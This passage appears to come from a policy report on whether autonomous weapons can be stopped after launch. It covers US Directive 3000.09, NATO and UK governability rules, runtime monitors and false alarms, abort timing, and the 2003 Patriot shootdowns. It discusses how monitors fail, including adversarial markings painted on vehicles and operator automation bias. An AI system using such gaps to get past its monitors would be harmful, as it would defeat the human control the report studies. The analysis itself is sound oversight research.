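The armed services submit their own weapons for review, and can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a particular weapon needs review. The department must keep a written record when it decides that an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless called for more clarity about who is responsible for deciding whether a weapon needs review.

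In its original form, Thistle has to pass twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Ending an attack | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or else terminates them or obtains operator input | No separate item |
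| Deactivation | No separate item | Clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time |
| AI principles | Plans for following them | Deployment and use consistent with them |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

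No item in the first review requires the officials to consider deactivation, which becomes a separate item only when the drone is nearly ready for service. If they then decide that Thistle needs a radio that reaches the box, the Army must find space and power for it in a finished airframe. A careful programme manager would raise the matter earlier, because the interface rules apply throughout the design and the plan for following the AI principles should cover governability.

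The directive also requires little evidence before fielding. The officials must verify that the deactivation procedures are clear, but the directive does not require them to demand a demonstration that Thistle obeys a stop command in flight, or to set a maximum delay. The requirement on reprogramming is stricter, since tests must already have shown that it can be done quickly, but new software helps only the drones still on the ground. The officials must also check that someone will monitor changes in the drone's use and surroundings that could cause failures.

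If the Army later gives Thistle substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings, beyond what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

Any of the four officials named in the table may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the approvals and checks for urgent military need. The directive's design rules still apply under a waiver. Thistle would still need clear procedures for deactivation, but no senior official would have to confirm that it had them. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The current waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to have lawyers review their weapons.

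Outsiders cannot tell whether any weapon has been through this process. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have done so, and reports that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons at a January 2023 briefing. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department still would not discuss such reviews that October.

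### No general duty to make a weapon recallable

Thistle could pass both reviews even though nobody can contact it once it is over the box. Under the Department of Defense's definitions, only one kind of autonomous weapon, the operator-supervised kind, must let an operator intervene and terminate engagements. The policy therefore permits autonomous weapons that nobody can recall, subject to approval.

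The directive's other rules do not fill the gap. A drone can satisfy the rule on time and area by breaking off its attack on its own, and a procedure for deactivating functions may apply only to the launcher. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The officer who draws Thistle's box exercises that judgement before launch.

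The best argument for a duty to provide a way to stop a weapon comes from the governability principle, which the directive repeats and applies to AI in weapons. The principle's deactivation clause covers "deployed systems", and a drone over a battlefield is deployed in the ordinary sense. But "deployed" can also describe a drone model that the Army has taken into service, and the Army could deactivate that model by grounding it. The principle also leaves open whether a person deactivates the drone or the drone deactivates itself.

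The principle also applies only to AI. Just Security describes the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. If such a weapon's seeker is too simple to count as AI, the principle does not cover the weapon.

Senior review gives makers of attack drones like Thistle little reason to add a way to intervene beyond what the text requires, because the drones need the review with or without one. The maker of a defensive gun does gain from adding one, since the gun is exempt from senior review only if operators can supervise it. The officials who approve Thistle have wide discretion and may well insist on a stop, but they could also decide that a small box, a short time limit and a distinctive target make it unnecessary. The ICRC's 2025 position allows something similar where intervention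 is not feasible, but it would also require Thistle to make itself harmless.

### "A human is always in the loop"

Officials have described US policy in much stronger terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official claiming that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In June 2026, an official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" (republished by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

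The statement to NOTUS is wrong about the directive, which does not use the phrase "in the loop". The phrase accurately describes only semi-autonomous weapons. The directive provides an approval procedure for autonomous ones. The Congressional Research Service states that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

The statement to Bloomberg may be true of current practice. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it adds that the department has never directly said that it has not. But "critical operational decisions" is a broad phrase. It covers a person's decision to send Thistle to a particular box. Read that way, every weapon that does not launch itself has a human in the loop, and the statement does not tell the public whether anyone can stop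 the weapon afterwards.

### What changed in 2026, and what has not appeared

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what US forces fire at. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders depend on a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future shift from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

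Such a move would make a working stop control far more important. When a person has to initiate each attack, none happens if the operator is distracted, unsure or cut off, but an attack initiated by the AI goes ahead unless the operator notices the mistake and steps in. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. The chapter describes a possible future, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that it exempts any weapon from Directive 3000.09.

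On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum contains no specific rule on stopping weapons, but it requires AI to be "steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

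The memorandum's wording is better than the governability principle in one way, because "as needed" also covers cases in which nothing has malfunctioned, such as the school bus beside the tank. But "corrective action" is a weak requirement, since it could mean a software update the following week. The memorandum does not require that military operators be able to deactivate a system. Its only provisions on switching systems off are meant to prevent companies and adversaries from disabling AI that the armed forces depend on.

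A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent the Secretary of Defense six questions about the update (Gallego, 2026). He asked how it would prevent friendly fire, including any caused by AI targeting recommendations, how the department would stop enemies from manipulating weapons to cause it, and what staff were assigned to limiting civilian harm. He did not ask whether an operator must be able to halt a weapon after launch. He wrote that existing procedures ensure that autonomous weapons "allow for termination", but this is true only in the sense that a weapon must break off or obtain input if it cannot stay within its limits. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. Only about a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had received none.

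By 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department had not published an updated directive. A trade site has claimed that one exists, but no official text confirms this. The department could have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, and NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex. An unpublished update would be hard to keep secret for long, however, because the department must inform the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

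Work on the weapons has continued in the meantime. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters for uncrewed systems that should be partly operational by October 2027. The article does not mention a new directive. For now, the 2023 version is the latest one publicly available.

### What Congress has written into law

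The statutes listed by the Congressional Research Service only require the department to report to Congress. The latest requirement, to notify Congress of waivers, came in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law. It may make officials more reluctant to grant waivers, but it does not affect weapon design.

The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would go much further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the text the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed in June. Autonomous weapons and military AI systems would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. The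 department would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a repository. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so the department could no longer abolish it on its own.

Read strictly, these provisions would rule out Thistle in its present form, because nobody can supervise a drone that is out of radio contact. On a looser reading, a 90-minute timer is arguably a method of termination, and the department could claim that an operator who follows the drone early in its flight is supervising it. The committee does not seem hostile to such weapons, since it also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the same bill authorises a separate command for autonomous systems.

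The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its draft. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate on the whole defence bill failed on 14 July. Democrats opposed it for other reasons, with their leader citing military action involving Iran and the level of spending. The House passed its own version on 22 July. MeriTalk mentions an AI incident-reporting programme in that version, but no duty to let operators intervene.

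On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the act. As far as public reports show, the Senate provisions had not become law by early December 2026. Even if the Senate passes them, negotiators could drop them when the House and Senate agree on a common text.

### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

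The governability principle appears to remain in force. The White House memorandum rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". It does not name the 2020 principles, which predate the Biden policy and which the 2023 directive incorporates. It orders the department to align its relevant policies with the memorandum, so a future text might replace "governable" with "controllable", though no public document has done so yet.

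A report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supports this reading. It treats the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the department's plan for putting its AI principles into practice, as current policy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April. The office responsible had filled three of its 10 posts as of February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

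The GAO also surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, a set of six from 2021 that grew out of the earlier principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, the monitoring answers bear directly on governability, because staff will not deactivate a system for unintended behaviour they have not noticed. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described the tenets as a memo that the department has signalled should be implemented, rather than an instruction.

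### How precise the directive should be

The directive is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and every situation. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the department drafted it to adapt to new technologies. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, warned that innovation can make an AI policy outdated within six months.

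Security is also an argument against requiring every weapon to accept commands in flight. An enemy can jam or take over a command link, while a drone that accepts no commands after launch is immune to false ones. The directive itself requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties.

Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems of autonomous weapons. Just Security makes the narrower criticism that the directive's definitions are unclear in difficult cases. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that it detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then search for the tanks and attack them individually. If it may, the weapon remains semi-autonomous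 and needs no senior review, even though its software has to identify which tanks belonged to the formation. The rule on time and area doesn't resolve the question, because the drones may still be within both limits.

The case for flexibility is convincing when it concerns how much human judgement a weapon needs, since any fixed number of approvals or seconds would be wrong for some weapons. It is much weaker when it concerns whether an operator can stop a weapon after launch. That depends on the weapon's design, and the department could require its programmes to disclose it without requiring that every weapon be stoppable. Each programme would state the last moment an operator can stop the weapon. If that moment is launch, the programme would have to show what limits the harm afterwards. Thistle's designers would have to state that nobody can call the drone back while it searches the box,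 and three senior officials would see that statement when deciding whether to approve it.

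## How NATO and its members put the governability principle into practice

NATO has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 and would have little power to impose one. Almost all the weapons used in a NATO operation would belong to national forces, whose governments buy them, write the rules for them and can withdraw them. The alliance itself owns headquarters, networks, software and a few surveillance aircraft. It can set conditions for the software it runs, but it relies on each member to keep its promise to make its own drones governable.

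In the 2021 strategy, NATO calls its principles "a baseline for Allies" and says they do not supersede existing national or international commitments. Verification can take place at NATO level, national level or both, so a member may be the only one to verify its own systems.

### What NATO has built since 2021

In October 2022 NATO published the terms of a new Data and AI Review Board, to which each member nominates one person. The board's job is to turn the six principles into practical tools. NATO expects the leaders of its own AI projects to assess themselves against the principles periodically, and its own bodies to comply with a certification standard once the board issues one. Member states can choose whether to use the board's tools. Under the published terms, the board has no power to inspect a weapon or order anyone to switch it off, and it should avoid raising "unnecessary barriers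 to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

One of those tools is a responsible-AI toolkit. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's director of responsible AI told a conference his office had worked with NATO to develop a version of the American toolkit mapped to NATO's principles. The American original is a self-evaluation resource, according to the procurement site Tradewind AI, so project teams use it to judge their own work. The Pentagon put its toolkit online from the start, but NATO does not appear to have published its version. A toolkit mapped to the principles should include questions about deactivation, but outsiders cannot see them.

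The certification standard was supposed to be firmer. The board began work on it on 7 February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. In November 2024 the British defence ministry said the board was still developing it, and no public text had appeared by early December 2026. Even a finished standard might do little to ensure that off switches work well, because NATO plans a "process standard", which certifies how a team works rather than what its product can do. In principle, a team could earn the certificate for a drone that takes 40 seconds to carry out a stop command, if it had assessed and documented the delay.

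NATO's autonomy implementation plan is more directly relevant to weapons. NATO confirms in the public summary that governability applies to autonomous systems that use AI, and wants members to be able to deploy "interoperable 'systems of systems'" and manage different levels of autonomy together. The summary sets no requirement for disengagement or deactivation beyond the principle itself.

The revised AI strategy of 2024, published three years after NATO adopted the principle, also lists governability without changing its wording. It adds that allied test facilities should be able to determine whether an AI application can be used safely and in line with the principles, but concedes that NATO still needs a better understanding of which skilled testers and certification bodies exist. The strategy also calls for "measurable steps" to integrate AI into members' forces, but does not call for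 measuring whether anyone can stop that AI.

These texts are summaries, and the full versions may contain more detail. The 2024 strategy is the latest public text on deactivation, and it in effect keeps the 2021 wording. Later public documents add nothing on the subject. NATO (2025) released a framework on data quality that August, and the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026) cites the principles as a guide for a fund that invests in start-ups.

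### What governability became inside NATO's technical agency

Street and Bjelogrlic (2024), two staff members of the NATO Communications and Information Agency, give the most detailed public account of how NATO's own developers read the principles, though they stress that their views are personal. Their chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* restates each principle from a developer's point of view. For governability, they ask developers to manage and monitor a system carefully throughout its life and to make sure that it "can be rolled-back if appropriate".

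Rolling software back means replacing the running version with an earlier one. Suppose a headquarters uses a program to rank incoming reports by urgency, and after an update it ranks every report written in Turkish too low. Administrators can restore last month's version within the hour, which is often better than switching the program off because the staff keep a working tool. But a rollback requires an earlier version that worked, does not correct decisions that officers made from the bad rankings, and cannot substitute for an abort button on a weapon.

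The chapter then sets out a method in which a team first estimates how much harm a failure could do, including operational, legal and physical risks, and places the system in a risk tier. The tier determines whether each check is required, recommended or unnecessary. The development team may skip even a required check if it decides that the check does not apply or is not feasible, as long as it documents why. For higher tiers, an independent party may cross-check the work.

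The checks fall into seven areas: data, models, explainability, fairness, integration with other systems, working methods and audit records. Human intervention is not one of them, although it could come up under integration. Street and Bjelogrlic list six common roles, from the commander with a problem to the reviewer, and give none of them the job of switching the system off. They say the list of roles is not exhaustive, so a project could add that job.

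This is a reasonable way to manage office software, which is probably most of what the agency's developers build. But the chapter's example of a high-risk tool is one for missile defence that activates a physical response, and a rollback there would come far too late. Street and Bjelogrlic describe the method without following a particular system through it, so we can't tell from their account whether anyone has had to roll a system back or how long it took.

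### What British rules require

The United Kingdom has published more specific rules than NATO. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean real-time supervision or only setting the weapon's operating limits. The ministry argues that requiring real-time supervision in every case could hamper operations. It gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person can react.

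Thistle, the imaginary American drone that searches a box beyond radio range, might well satisfy this policy, because an officer draws the box and sets the time limit. The ministry also states that the UK neither has nor intends to develop fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. This pledge would not necessarily exclude Thistle either.

The policy has stronger requirements on responsibility. It requires "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". It also directs duty holders, the people who answer for activities that could endanger life, not to accept responsibility for a system unless they can "exercise control commensurate with the various risks". A duty holder who cannot recall a drone flying over a town therefore has grounds to refuse responsibility for it.

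The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 turns the policy into instructions. Under its public first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". The responsible organisation must also halt deployment or development "in a safe manner" when severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent.

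This rule improves on the NATO principle in several ways. It requires people to stop the system, and the publication uses "must" for compulsory requirements, whereas the NATO principle calls only for the ability to take steps. The trigger does not depend on anyone's intentions, so the rule could cover a drone that works as designed but attacks the wrong people. Someone also has to review the system before it returns to service.

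Other provisions make the rule easier to apply. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and limit its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. They must monitor its performance and surroundings, and demonstrate that it behaves safely when it receives inputs outside those conditions. Where an enemy might push the AI outside them, teams must consider how it should fail, including whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational" (keep working despite the fault), a choice that arises with a missile-defence battery.

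The rule sets no time limit. "Taken out of use" most naturally describes an organisation withdrawing a type of equipment, so a unit could comply by grounding its drones the morning after one went astray. The publication does not require every weapon to accept a stop command after launch. It also lets teams depart from requirements their AI cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the whole document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

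### Who answers for a British system

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send an annual statement of ethical assurance to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. That official or, in exceptional cases, a minister approves projects with critical ethical risks, while the organisation itself approves those with minor risks.

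By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated such an officer, including the Army and the nuclear weapons company AWE. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", and excludes system-level assurance and operational deployment from it. In practice, the operator or a commander would decide whether to stop a drone in flight. The duty holder answers for having accepted the risk, and the senior officer for whether the organisation had a proper process. This division is sensible in principle, but after an accident each of them could blame one of the others.

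According to the same report, the ministry's implementation of responsible AI is at "a formative stage". Outsiders cannot follow it closely. *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory, states that the second part of the publication, which contains the ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which shows suppliers what evidence the ministry expects.

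### When an ally's drone goes wrong

Suppose Thistle is flying to its search box during a NATO operation and is still within radio range. A British soldier with a surveillance drone sees Thistle leave its route and begin to circle over a village full of British troops.

The soldier has no control link to Thistle and no authority over it, so on the UK's reading of Additional Protocol I, the soldier has no duty to cancel its attack. The quickest remedy is probably to call the Americans. The soldier has to recognise the drone as American, find the unit that launched it and convince someone there that it has gone wrong before the American operator can send a command, all within the intervention window. If Thistle flies out of radio range during the call, its operator can't stop it either.

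The multinational commander could order the American unit to launch no more drones, but that would not stop Thistle. The British troops could shoot Thistle down to protect themselves, but it carries a warhead and may fall on the village. Jamming it might block the command the American operator is trying to send.

NATO's public texts do not specify who should act. Members commit to the principles for AI applications that "they develop and consider for deployment", which suggests that the United States is the ally that must be able to stop Thistle. The texts assign no role to an ally who only sees the problem, and contain no common stop signal or duty to warn each other. A real operation would have procedures for controlling fire and airspace that may well cover the case, but they are not public.

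The British have more control over their own use of advisory software. Say a British headquarters uses an American program to propose targets, and the program starts marking ambulances as military lorries. Under Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence must satisfy itself that foreign AI meets British policy before using it, and the stop rule would oblige the headquarters to stop using the program. But the Americans could keep running it, and other allies may already have copied its target list into their own systems. Street and Bjelogrlic call this interoperability risk, the danger that a failure in one AI system spreads to others. The ministry accepts that partners may build or use AI in ways incompatible with British policy, and describes how to make allied systems work together, ethically and technically, as "a live discussion".

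If every NATO member had a code that could stop every other member's drones, an enemy could ground all of those drones by stealing the code from just one of the 32 members.

### National discretion and the problem of checking

There are good reasons to leave the details to governments. Britain is bound by Additional Protocol I but the United States is not, and a ship's missile defences must be stopped in a different way from a program that ranks reports. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, combines five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict into 75 distinct contexts in which forces may have to apply NATO's principles. For example, an underwater vehicle may have to avoid a mine in real time with little help from an operator, while a decision about a possible satellite collision usually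 unfolds over hours or days, so a single deadline for human intervention would not suit both.

But Meerveld and Lindelauf still warn that the lack of clear, actionable guidance leads to inconsistent use, which could reduce trust in AI systems and damage the alliance's moral authority. If context matters so much, NATO needs more detailed rules for particular contexts, and it has so far published none on stopping a system.

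The more serious criticism is that nobody outside a government can check whether it keeps its promise. NATO's project leaders assess their own projects, members choose whether to use the board's tools, and British organisations send their assurance statements to their own ministry. A member could call a drone governable without showing other members or the public that a stop command works.

Keeping the public from knowing how to stop a weapon is justified, because an enemy could use the same information, but that is a poor reason to withhold it from allies fighting alongside. NATO could ask any member that brings an autonomous weapon to a joint operation to tell its allies who can stop it, how to reach that person, and after what point nobody can stop it. This would not require common laws or a shared code.

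## Detecting a fault and intervening in time

The British soldier who saw Thistle circling over a village could tell at once that something was wrong. Most faults have no such witness, so either software has to detect them or an operator has to notice them on a screen, and the stop has to take effect before any harm occurs.

### What a runtime monitor checks

A runtime monitor is software that checks an AI system while it is working and raises an alarm or triggers a stop when something looks wrong. It looks for conditions in which mistakes are more likely, because it usually cannot determine whether the system has identified a target correctly. If it could, engineers would use the monitor itself to choose the targets.

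One such condition is an input unlike the training data. If engineers trained Thistle's software on summer photographs of rocket launchers, a monitor can measure how much each new camera image differs from those photographs and raise an alarm when the camera shows a snow-covered valley. A monitor can also check confidence, the score that the software gives its own answer, and might block any attack in which the score for "rocket launcher" is below 90%. Fixed limits, such as Thistle's search box and its 90-minute time limit, are the easiest to check because the monitor needs only a clock and a position fix.

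Suppose a lorry carrying drainage pipes drives into the box on a clear summer day, and from above the pipes look like launch tubes. The image resembles the training photographs, the software gives "rocket launcher" a score of 97%, and the flight has lasted only 50 minutes. Thistle passes every check and dives at a civilian driver. The high score doesn't prevent this because the same software that misidentified the lorry also calculated the score.

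The ICRC warned in its 2019 paper that image-recognition software does not understand meaning or context, and so makes mistakes a human never would. The introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* notes that small changes to a picture can fool a neural network. An enemy who discovers such a change could paint it on a vehicle, and a monitor that checks only for large differences from the training data might miss it.

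### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 missions, and the monitor detects 95% of faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of sound missions. In 100,000 missions, it would detect 95 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 sound missions. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95 would be correct, or about 9%.

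The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

| Per 100,000 missions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| The monitor catches every fault | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| False alarms on 0.1% of sound missions | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Faults in 1 of every 100 missions | 950 | 990 | 49% |

Catching more faults barely helps, whereas cutting false alarms helps a great deal. But the usual way to cut false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, which makes it miss more real faults.

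About 91% of the original monitor's alarms are false. Operators who work with such a monitor for months will probably learn to dismiss its alarms, or at least to finish what they are doing before they look. Either response is reasonable for any single alarm, but the habit makes the monitor nearly useless when a real fault occurs.

Silence causes the opposite problem, because only five of the 98,906 missions on which the monitor stays silent are faulty, and an operator has good reason to relax. But the faults it misses may well include confident mistakes like the one about the pipes, which only a person is likely to catch. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people put in less effort when an AI system gave a confident prediction. The best policy in their experiment was to automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. That works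 for fact-checking, where an occasional confident error does limited damage, but in a weapon it would let Thistle attack the lorry without human approval.

Engineers can avoid the problem of trust by letting the monitor stop the system automatically. Under the original assumptions, this would interrupt 999 sound missions to stop 95 faulty ones. That may be worthwhile for a loitering munition that can climb away and try again, but each unnecessary stop of a battery defending a town could let a missile through.

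### The time available to stop an attack

Once a fault shows itself, a stop by an operator succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to give the command + time to transmit it + time for it to take effect < intervention window.

As an illustration, a hypothetical munition begins its dive 700 metres from its target and travels at 70 metres a second, which leaves 10 seconds before impact. A child is visible beside the target from the start of the dive. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the child, 4 to decide to abort and 1 to press the button. The signal takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs 2 seconds to pull out. The abort therefore takes 10.5 seconds, half a second too long to prevent the strike.

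In this example, the command reaches the munition after 8.5 seconds, when the munition is 105 metres from the target but needs 140 metres to pull out. To the operator, it would seem that the button had not worked. Even an instant radio link would not save the child, because the total time would still be 10 seconds, leaving no margin. An operator who decided one second faster would narrowly succeed.

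A longer dive helps only if the operator can use the extra time. Starting 1,400 metres away doubles the dive to 20 seconds, but if the camera cannot show a child clearly until the munition is 500 metres away, the operator has about 7 seconds to react in either case. A better camera might help more than a faster radio. All these figures assume a working link, which an enemy may jam.

An operator who watches several munitions is less likely to intervene in time. If there are four, and the operator checks each video feed for 3 seconds in turn, a child who appears just after the operator looks away goes unseen for 9 seconds, which raises the total to 19.5 seconds. If two munitions dive at the same moment, the operator spends 8 seconds on the first before sending the command, which leaves 2 seconds for the other.

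A monitor could direct the operator to the right screen, but it would produce more false alarms as the number of munitions grew. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per flight, a launch of 20 munitions would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator might then be examining a working munition while a faulty one dived.

### How Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft

The best-documented failures to catch a fault in time come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software followed programmed rules rather than learning from data, but its crews, like anyone who supervises an AI weapon, had to decide quickly whether the machine was wrong.

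The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the system classifying the aircraft as a missile and the aircraft's destruction, but that covers more than the decision.

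None of the checks identified the Tornado as friendly. The Ministry of Defence found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because engineers had based them on missiles from around the world, and that the Tornado's descent happened to fit those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may have had no warning of it. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed identification equipment, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew about the failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification system that might have recognised the aircraft.

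The crew could have held fire. According to the British inquiry, the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

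After this accident, commanders added a safeguard by having batteries keep their software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which apparently gave commanders a second look before each launch. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017), a think-tank paper by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who later led a study of the shootdowns.

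The safeguard failed on 2 April, when Patriot operators mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported a missile, the command centre designated it as one, and seconds later a second battery detected it too. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre ordered two missiles fired, and they destroyed the jet, which was flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

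Hawley gives a different account of the last step, in which no one ordered a launch. Radar interference had created a false track, and an officer at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor then searched for a missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft. If Hawley is right, the safeguard depended on the officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

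Patriot also let operators abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it concluded there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. He considers that conclusion hindsight. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why nobody overrode the system

In both cases the operators had some means of preventing or stopping the attack, but did not use it because they believed the display, as the Army had taught them to. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. A longer-term cause, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), was that training had concentrated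 on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft "have atrophied".

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that the software could misclassify aircraft, but that this information did not reach operator training. He also quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

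The crews had little other information. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The battery that shot down the Tornado was an extreme case because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

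The task was harder because enemy missiles were rare. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board described this as a ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. If software recognised all nine missiles but also misread one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would produce 41 false tracks, and only 18% of its warnings would be correct. The true error rate may have been much lower, but the board pointed out that, with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

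Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They lose concentration when nothing happens, they lose skill because the machine does the work, and they need time to understand the situation again when something goes wrong. Automation thus lengthens the time operators take to notice a fault and decide what to do, often in the same systems whose speed shortens the time available to intervene.

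### What experiments show about automation bias

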